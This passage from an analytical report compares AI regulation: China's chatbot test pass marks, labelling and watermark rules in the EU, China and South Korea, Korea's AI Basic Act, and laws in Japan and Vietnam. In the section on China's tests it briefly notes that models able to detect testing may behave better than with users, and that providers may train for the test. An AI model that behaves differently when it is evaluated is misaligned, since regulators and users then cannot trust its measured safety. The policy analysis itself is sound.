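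Services are being filed at a faster rate. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, of which 446 were new that year. Almost 500 more were added in the first ten months of 2026. The latest batch includes three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction, a type for which the CAC proposed separate rules in December 2025. Foreign companies also file. A headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI service completed a filing to cover tablets and laptops.

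These totals can't show how strict the process is, because the government publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can adjust the model and try again. Some companies may spend a long time doing so.

The published pass marks also appear to be minimums. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, said provincial offices often demand higher scores. NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article that gives much higher figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 questions to refuse, about half of them political. These accounts predate the final standard, and the lawyers said procedures kept changing,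 so current demands may differ.

Chinese officials have also visited AI companies' offices to question models on politically sensitive topics, according to a Financial Times report cited in PC Gamer's *China is dispatching crack teams of AI interrogators*.

### Weighing the pass marks

A numerical pass mark has advantages over a duty to be "appropriately" accurate. A company knows what to measure before it launches a product, and an official with access to the model and the question bank can repeat the measurement. The regulator can also keep a failing service off the market, whereas most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess themselves and face the authorities only later.

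However, each company writes its own test questions, marks the answers and may train its model for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not require these questions to differ from the ones that produce the final score, so that score may overstate the model's safety. Scores from different companies aren't comparable either, because a model that scores 95% on easy questions may be less safe than one that scores 91% on hard ones.

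The test consists of plain questions and answers and does not require red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. Models that can detect that they are being tested may also behave better than they do with users.

Outside assessors could help, and TC260-003 allowed companies to use them, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that practically nobody did. Woo reports in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help AI companies to pass. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a market for censorship technology that makes compliance cheaper. An agency paid to get a model through a test has little reason to look for failures the test doesn't cover.

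The documents are also hard to verify. A Beijing technology worker quoted by Bit Wise argued that companies may train on forbidden data and conceal it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in its introduction to the translated standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

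Officials' own questions are probably the best protection against training for the test, provided that companies don't know them in advance. But keeping them secret makes the system less clear, because a developer can meet every published figure and still not know what the official in its province will ask. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the risks, the method and the pass marks, but not the questions. It could also set a minimum score for each risk and require a margin above the pass mark to allow for chance.

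Such changes would improve the measurement without changing what it measures. Another government could use the same procedure to test for different risks, such as help with cyberattacks instead of criticism of the ruling party. It would still have to decide which answers are unacceptable. A regulator that can block a chatbot over its answers has considerable power over speech, even with a much shorter list of risks than China's.

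The political requirements also affect people outside China. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested models from ten companies with links to China and found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official narratives. The pass mark may be part of the reason, because it applies to a model's direct output. A company can't meet it with an external filter alone and has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers, which the model may also give to users in Europe.

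## Duties to label AI-generated content in the EU, China and South Korea

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Similar duties took effect in South Korea in January 2026 and in the EU in August 2026. All three sets of rules are meant to let people know when AI generated what they are reading, hearing or watching, but they make different parties responsible for the labelling.

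Suppose a bank advertises a savings account with an AI-generated video of its chief executive. The company behind the video generator could mark the file, the bank could put a visible label on the video, and the social network showing the advertisement could add its own notice.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. Providers of chatbots must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation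 on them.

In the example, the generator's maker embeds the mark and the bank labels the video. If the bank had instead ordered the advertisement from an agency and let the agency decide whether to use AI, the agency would have to label the video, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

Under the guidelines, which are not binding, a chatbot must identify itself at least once at the start of each session, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. A mark does not comply unless there is a way to detect it. AI-written summaries need a mark, but translations and grammar corrections do not. Source code and short sequences of numbers, which would include a credit score, are also exempt.

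Deployers must also disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has gone through human review or editorial control. As with the British rule on automated decisions, this exemption gives publishers a reason to count a quick read as a review.

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes no duty on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes or on platforms that only spread other people's content, because neither are deployers. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the Act does not require this. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that it is unclear how liability would be divided between the parties if someone removes the mark from a deepfake that then spreads widely.

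Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, so the marking duty has covered most familiar image generators for less than a week.

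### What a detector measures

*Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside the picture or text, such as the name of the AI system and the time of creation. The provider can sign it cryptographically, and a detector checks whether the signature matches the content. False alarms are rare, but accurate metadata can still mislead. For example, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label in 2024 after photographers complained that small retouches had triggered it. Detectors often miss AI-generated content because many websites discard metadata when they resize an upload.

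A *statistical watermark* is part of the content itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding token sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. If the lists are equally long, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones. The detector measures how far the actual number, *G*, exceeds this:

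z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose a watermarked text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. Then z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 cases. If editing removes the signal from 40% of the tokens, the expected number of green tokens falls to 118 and z to about 2.5, so a detector that requires a z of 4 would miss the text. It would still detect a 1,000-token text with the same initial share of green tokens and the same editing, because z would be about 5.7.

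The provider could catch the short text by lowering the threshold to 2.5, but about one unmarked text in 160 would trigger a false alarm. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about 60 students. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the same research group found that the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise a text that people had thoroughly rewritten, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Most emails and social media posts are much shorter than that.

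Image watermarks make tiny changes across the pixels. In one common design, the changes encode a string of bits, and the detector counts how many it can read back correctly. Suppose the detector requires 40 matches out of 48 bits. An unmarked picture matches each bit half the time by chance, so it would pass only about once in 600,000 cases. If each bit still has a 90% chance of being read correctly after compression and cropping, the detector recognises 95% of marked pictures. At 80% per bit, it recognises only 36%. These figures assume that errors in different bits are independent, which they often aren't. A modest loss of image quality can therefore make a watermark much less reliable, and a test on unedited pictures would not reveal this.

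In *fingerprinting*, the provider stores a compact description of everything its system produces, without changing the content. A detector then measures how closely a new file matches a stored description. False alarms occur when two different pictures have similar descriptions. The detector may miss a generated picture because somebody altered it heavily or because the provider never stored its description. The method also requires a large database of what customers have made, which is a privacy risk.

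All these detectors can fail to find a mark in AI-generated content, and most recognise only the marks of particular providers, so a negative result is weak evidence that a person made the content. A positive result is stronger evidence of the content's origin, but it is not evidence of whether the content is true.

### The EU's code of practice on marking

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out measures for meeting these requirements. Providers who sign it must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Text outside such files can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text doesn't need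 one. Fingerprinting is optional and is not enough by itself.

If the bank's chatbot writes a customer a long letter and exports it as a PDF, the letter therefore needs both layers. If the customer then copies the text into an email, only the watermark can remain.

Signatories must offer a free detector, although small providers may charge heavy users. Signatories may limit the detector for loose text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because its results can mislead. This limit seems sensible given the essay example, but it means ordinary readers can't check the content they probably see most often.

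The code lists the ordinary changes that marks should survive, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning, but sets no minimum survival rate. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates", and until recognised benchmarks exist they use their own. Their results will therefore be hard to compare, as with China's chatbot tests, unless a regulator fixes the test files, the list of edits and a maximum false-alarm rate.

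Another weakness is that some detectors recognise only one company's marks. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) mentions a research demo that helps people tell whether an image came from Meta's own AI. According to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), Google has been working with other companies, including OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA, to promote trust across platforms. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the file showing which detector to use. Until then, a journalist checking a suspicious picture may have to try several detectors.

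For deployers, the code prescribes a visible label with the letters "AI". On a deepfake video, the label must appear at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Artistic and satirical works may use a less intrusive notice.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed its section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI, which both run popular image generators. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions from the authorities. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would, since the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

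### China's duties for platforms and users

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies, cover more of the steps between generating content and viewing it. Providers must put a visible or audible label on output that could confuse the public, such as cloned voices, swapped faces and chatbot text. They must also put a hidden label in file metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

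An accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, unlike the one that sets pass marks for chatbots. It is also unusually exact. The lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay visible for at least two seconds. An audio label can be spoken or can be a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Inspectors can easily check these requirements, but they cover only how a label is presented. Like the EU's code, they don't specify how many hidden labels must survive.

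Platforms must look for labels and add their own. If a hidden label in the metadata identifies a video as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the video AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it may be. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it must describe the video as suspected AI content. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. App stores must check whether the apps they accept comply.

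The bank's video would thus get a notice even if the bank forgot to label it, provided that the hidden label survived or the platform's software detected signs of AI generation. The software would also flag some genuine videos by mistake. If a platform receives 10 million genuine videos a day and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, 100,000 genuine videos a day will be marked as suspected AI content. The content number in the hidden label could also help the authorities trace a file to the account that produced it, which they could use against satirists as well as fraudsters.

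A user may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider can agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months.

### South Korea's Article 31

Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets three duties. A company that offers a product or service based on generative or high-impact AI must tell users beforehand that it uses such AI. It must also label generative output as AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality, the company must make sure users can clearly recognise it as artificial. As in the EU, artistic works may carry the notice in a form that does not spoil them.

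The Act's implementing decree lets companies use a machine-readable label for ordinary output, as long as they tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated it. The rule for deepfakes is stricter, so an invisible watermark may be enough for a cartoon, but a realistic video of the chief executive needs a notice that people can perceive.

South Korea's labelling duty under Article 31 falls on companies that provide AI products and services. It does not apply to those who merely use such tools, whom the government's guidance treats as users. If a bank makes an advertisement with an AI video generator, the company that provides the generator must show the bank that the video is artificial, but Article 31 does not require the bank to tell viewers. In December 2025 the government announced separate plans to make advertisers label AI-generated advertisements.

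| Party | EU | China | South Korea (Article 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the generator | Machine-readable mark and a detector | Visible label if the output could confuse people, and hidden label in files | Label on output; clear notice for deepfakes |
| Business that publishes a deepfake made with it | Must disclose it | Must declare and label it | No duty if it only uses the tool |
| Private person who posts one | No duty if the use is purely personal | Must declare and label it | No duty |
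| Platform that spreads it | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check for labels and add a notice | No duty if it only hosts the content |

The penalties are also mild. A company that fails to give advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly €18,000), but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. One that leaves output unlabeled can be fined only after it ignores an order to correct the problem.

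Bills introduced in 2026 would narrow the Korean labeling duty or divide it between the makers of AI generators and the publishers of their output. There is a good case for both changes. Readers who see the same notice on every AI-assisted slide and product description will probably stop noticing it, so a narrower duty might help people keep noticing deepfake labels. Dividing the duty makes sense because only the generator's maker can embed a watermark in every file, but it doesn't know, as the publisher does, who will see the result and whether it might fool them.

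### How many services comply

Most figures predate the EU's duty and describe what companies did voluntarily. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. Large companies that build their own models are easier to reach than the many small apps that run on other companies' models, which is one reason the EU's code encourages model makers to build in the watermark. The code's first draft would have required signatories to do so.

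Marks also get lost or ignored before content reaches viewers. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that only about 30% of 516 test posts of AI-generated images and videos on major platforms received a correct label. The same month, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its metadata intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated to users that the video was artificial, in a notice in its description.

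These tests measured the whole chain, so they can't show whether a mark was lost during upload or the platform chose not to display it. The result is the same for viewers, but regulators would need to know the difference, because a better watermark only helps if marks are being lost, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives regulators little power over what platforms display.

### Whether labels create trust

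The Commission's guidelines expect transparency to help people make informed decisions and to safeguard trust. Experiments give this only partial support.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports a study of almost 5,000 people in the US and the UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made participants rate it as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants seem to have assumed that "AI-generated" meant that no human had been involved.

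An accurate label can make people doubt accurate news. This gives a newspaper that uses AI carefully a reason to avoid the label, and Article 50 lets it do so if an editor takes responsibility for the content. The doubt that labels can cause also supports the code's suggestion that deployers say whether AI generated the content or only modified it.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested whether labels make AI-written messages less persuasive. Each of 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, which was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds.

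That result damages the case for labels less than it may appear, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so people who ignored the label were not necessarily making a mistake. But a deepfake's effect depends on the viewer believing that the event took place, which neither experiment tested. The case for labels is probably strongest for deepfakes, and South Korea's stricter rule for realistic content reflects this better than a uniform duty would.

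People who get used to labels may take a missing one as a sign that something is real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 videos are AI-generated and that platforms label 30% of these, as in Indicator's test. AI-generated videos make up 10% of the total and still make up 7.2% of the 970 videos without a label. These 70 unlabelled AI-generated videos are likely to include most of those whose makers wanted to deceive.

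## South Korea's AI Basic Act, compared with Japan's and Vietnam's laws

South Korea's labelling duty is one article of the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026. The Act also requires human oversight of some AI systems and risk management for the largest models. It therefore includes transparency, oversight and safety requirements, although its main numerical threshold, for training compute, only determines which models the safety duties cover.

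Much of the Act is industrial policy. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, describes it as the first statute to combine a national AI strategy, support for the industry and regulation. The articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) cover topics from start-ups to data centres, and the main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36.

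Those duties apply to two kinds of company. A developer develops AI and provides it to others, while an AI-using operator offers a product or service based on a developer's AI. Eichen, who wrote a guide to the Act's decree and guidelines, warns that these roles don't neatly match the EU's providers and deployers. Foreign companies are covered if their AI may affect users in South Korea. Those without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if they are large enough, for example if they have a million daily users there.

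### The duties for high-impact AI

High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines it as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in one of ten listed areas. These include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations and the assessment of school pupils. One entry covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The government can add areas by decree.

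The area in which a company uses AI matters, not the company's industry. A car-parts maker that ranks job applicants with AI is using it in a listed area, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*.

Article 33 requires companies to assess for themselves whether a product's AI is high-impact before they offer the product. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, but the ministry's answer does not bind a court. A company that decides its AI is not high-impact should still record its reasons, since otherwise it can't prove it carried out the review.

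If the AI is high-impact, Article 34 imposes five duties. The ministry's guidelines, which are not binding, divide the work between the developer and the AI-using operator. If a software firm develops a credit score and a bank uses it, the division looks roughly like this:

| Duty | Software firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and treat risks from data, design and testing | Find and treat risks from actual use, including those that complaints reveal |
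| Explanation | Document how the score works and which data trained it | Publish how people can get an explanation, and provide it |
| User protection | Build in error detection and test varied scenarios | Test the score in its own setting, and offer ways to object and get redress |
| Human oversight | Build stop and diagnostic tools, and set criteria for intervention | Apply the criteria and give staff the power to override or disable the system |
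| Records | Document all these measures and keep the documents for five years | The same |

Both companies must also publish the main points of their plans and the contact details of the person responsible for the system. The bank may adopt the firm's measures for the first three duties if it hasn't materially changed the system, but it can't do so for human oversight or records. This makes sense because the firm doesn't know whether the bank's loan officers have enough time to review a score.

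The explanation should cover the result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, but only as far as this is technically feasible. A formula with twenty weights is easy to explain this way. For a large model, the firm might argue that nobody can extract the main criteria, and it would initially decide for itself whether that is true. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains no such exception.

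Article 35, on impact assessments, is weaker still. Companies need only make an effort to assess how their high-impact AI affects fundamental rights, by identifying the people affected, the constitutional rights at stake and ways to reduce the harm. Eichen reports that companies may reuse documents they prepared for the EU's fundamental rights assessment or for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission rejected that standard partly because of how it defines risk, and documents prepared for it might contain little about applicants' rights.

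These duties are mostly process rules, with a few design rules such as the emergency stop. None sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Under Article 30, the government supports verification and certification of AI safety, which could produce independent evidence, but certification is voluntary.

### How a human reviewer can take a system out of the rules

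When the Act took effect, the government said no service in South Korea counted as high-impact. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials understood the category as fully automated systems in critical sectors. They said self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above, which need no human driver under set conditions, could qualify in the future.

The statutory definition of high-impact AI depends on the area of use and the potential effect, and does not mention human involvement. The guidelines add a second step. Once a company finds that it uses its AI in a listed area, it must consider how severe and frequent the possible harm is, how many people it could affect, and how much a person actually takes part in the decision. According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes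 the final decision, but it is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality. Human involvement is only one factor, and it doesn't count for medical devices, because their status follows from their class under another law.

The officials' reading was therefore narrower than the guidelines. If an AI system ranks job applicants and a manager clicks "approve" under each ranking, the system is not fully automated, but it would probably be high-impact under the guidelines. 이 argues that a screen with only an approval button leaves a record that the human's role was a formality. It seems likely that at least one Korean bank or employer was using such a system in January 2026, given that the British regulator found many employers who were probably automating recruitment decisions without realising it.

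A bank whose officers review each score can reasonably conclude that its system is not high-impact. It then doesn't have to give applicants any of the protections in Article 34, including the explanation and the complaints procedure. The Act also doesn't require the bank to tell them that it uses AI, unless the AI is generative. Under the EU's AI Act, the same bank would have to meet the deployer's duties, because Article 14 requires human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk systems and doesn't exempt systems that have it.

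A reasonable case for the Korean approach is that it spares companies paperwork where a person is already responsible for the decision, and gives them a reason to keep that person. But it assumes that the person improves the decisions. The loan officer in the earlier worked example made the results worse, but overrode the system often enough to suggest substantive review. The guidelines would therefore probably exempt the bank's arrangement and regulate the system that decided alone and made fewer errors.

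The test is also somewhat circular. Article 34 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but AI with good human oversight often doesn't count as high-impact. If a bank complies by giving its officers time, information and real authority, the duty may no longer apply to it. The bank could then stop keeping the records that would show whether its officers had gradually started to approve everything. The ministry could avoid this by classifying a system according to the harm it could do without a reviewer, and counting the reviewer as one of the required safeguards.

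### The compute threshold for the largest models

Article 32 imposes safety duties on the developers of very large models. Under the decree, a model is covered only if its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have a broad and significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, lists the same three conditions. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the threshold is the total number used in training, although some English summaries mistakenly give it in operations per second. The ministry, MSIT, considered the American threshold when it chose the figure.

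A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does roughly twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, which brings the total to six operations. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

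6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is just above the threshold.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Korean figure, though some accounts give the same threshold for both. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would reach it. EU law presumes that any model crossing the threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer has to argue otherwise. In South Korea, the other two conditions must hold as well. The EU's safety duties for such models had already applied since August 2025 when Korean officials called theirs a world first.

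Compute is popular with lawmakers because it is easy to measure without first agreeing on what counts as a dangerous answer. A developer running 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days. The developer can calculate this before training begins, and an inspector could compare the figure with the developer's chip purchases and electricity use.

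However, a model's danger depends on what it can do and who uses it, which training compute does not directly measure. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train this year could be matched next year with 10²⁶ FLOP and the year after with about 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is below the Korean threshold. A small model trained on biological data could also be dangerous in ways that a much larger chatbot is not.

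Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

The two further conditions can't make up for this, because a model must meet all three. They can exempt a large, harmless model, but they can't bring in a small, dangerous one. A model may also stop meeting the condition about state-of-the-art technology when a competitor releases a better model, even though the older model is no safer than before.

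The developer of a model that qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. A group independent of its development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks, and the developer must repeat the assessment after taking measures to confirm that they worked. The developer must also monitor for safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model, and report them to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of them. The EU generally allows up to 15 days to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

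These duties seem not to have applied to anyone so far. In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions, and no later finding to the contrary appears to be public. Outside estimates put the training compute of some models released in 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, above 10²⁶ FLOP. If they are right, the government must have believed that these models failed one of the other conditions. The leading models of the time were presumably state of the art, so the unmet condition was probably the potential for a broad impact.

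This last condition requires a judgement about risk, so a developer has to conclude that its model could do widespread harm before it has a duty to assess that harm. The three-month deadline for sending its safety documents to the ministry also starts only when somebody has determined that the model meets the conditions.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluation and safety checks whenever AI reaches certain levels of ability. 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, sees a similarity between this proposal and Article 32 of the Korean act, which adds safety duties once a model crosses a threshold. The similarity is limited, because the Korean threshold depends partly on compute and the developer does the assessment itself.

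### The first year in practice

During the grace period on fines, the government will generally not investigate companies either. The International Trade Administration mentions exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties already apply, and the ministry can still order a company to correct a breach.

Fines will be small even after the grace period ends, because the maximum of 30 million won is not limited to the labelling article. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach. A bank would therefore not be fined for a poor risk plan unless it also ignored an order to correct it. For a large bank, the fine would probably be less than the cost of writing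 the plan. In the EU, the maximum fine for a large company is at least €15 million for breaching either the high-risk duties or the labelling rules.

Companies have mostly been trying to find out whether the rules apply to them. By late September, the government's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact status (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant impact", and that binding law, not ministry notices, should set the criteria. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest (서울신문, 2026, *[단독] "AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*).

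One open question is whether the Act covers the loan example, since it applies to companies that *provide* AI or products and services based on it. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer quoted by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, warned in November that a bank that builds its own loan-screening system could claim to provide only loans. The bank would then be neither a developer nor an AI-using operator, and it wouldn't have to tell applicants that AI assessed them, which would make it hard for them to object.

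Kang said only that the law should rule this reading out, not that it is correct. Some internal use is clearly outside the Act. For example, another lawyer, 이 (2026), notes in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company does not become an AI-using operator just because its staff summarise documents with a chatbot. Loan screening is different because the output determines what happens to someone outside the company. Eichen reads the notice duty as apparently covering companies that use a high-impact system to provide another service.

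That broader reading seems better. The Act names loan assessments as an example of high-impact use, and banks make those assessments. If a bank that built its own scoring system were exempt because its product is a loan, a bank that bought its scores from a software firm could make much the same argument, and the loan entry would cover little more than the firms that sell such scores. The EU avoided this problem by defining a provider to include a company that puts a system into service for its own use.

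The boundaries are unclear elsewhere too. Kang asked whether the entry on loans and hiring also covers insurance premiums, automated investment and personnel decisions after hiring. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may not be high-impact. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said the Act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators or to compensate victims. He wants companies to decide in advance which of an AI agent's actions need human approval.

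Critics have called the Act both too weak and too strict. When the government published its draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and complained, among other things, that the safety duties covered far too few systems, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Industry representatives said the rules would make Korean companies less competitive. The American technology association CCIA (2025) objected that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and that the decree should separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their services. The guidelines now do much of this. ITIF criticised the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates".

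Every company that uses AI in a listed area has to spend money classifying it under vague criteria. If nearly all of them conclude that a human reviewer takes them out of the category, the public gets little protection in return. Clearer criteria would reduce companies' costs, but the people affected would benefit much only if the law treated human review differently.

Members of the National Assembly proposed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the government designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety, which might include models that Article 32 doesn't cover. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. A third would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly influences how employers assign work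 or manage staff.

Many of these may not pass soon. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee adopted principles for future AI laws (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee prefers amending existing laws to writing new ones, and clarifying companies' duties to adding more. It makes an exception where misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives or basic rights that current law can't handle. The amendments that took effect on 21 July mostly promote AI, for example by making it easier for public bodies to buy it.

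### Japan and Vietnam

Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on cooperation. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan and guidelines. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act doesn't list high-risk uses, require tests or impose fines. If someone's use of AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and give the company guidance or advice. The Act therefore doesn't require a Japanese bank to let a loan officer overrule a credit score or to tell applicants about the score, although financial and data-protection laws still apply.

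During the Korean grace period, the two countries differ less in practice than in their statutes. The main difference is that the Korean ministry can order a company to change its conduct and can eventually fine it for refusing.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the EU's model. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and providers classify their own. The medium level covers systems that could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and go through a conformity assessment. An outside body must certify the conformity of certain systems on a government list before anyone uses them, while providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves.

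Vietnam has therefore adopted more of the EU's regulatory system than South Korea has, and on a similar timetable. Most systems already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, but those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. A bank's existing credit-scoring system, for example, must comply three months before the EU's duties on credit scoring are due to begin.

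## Disclosure duties in the United States

The US Congress has passed no general law on AI, and the federal government has mostly collected voluntary promises. Most binding rules therefore come from states and cities, and many of them rely on disclosure. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, and California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws set no pass marks of the kind China uses, so an employer in New York City can publish a bad audit result and keep using the tool.

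### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The disclosure duty with the longest record comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. As quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it allows an employer to use such a tool only if the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year. An independent auditor must conduct the audit, and the employer must publish information about it and notify candidates.

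The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward, and then compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

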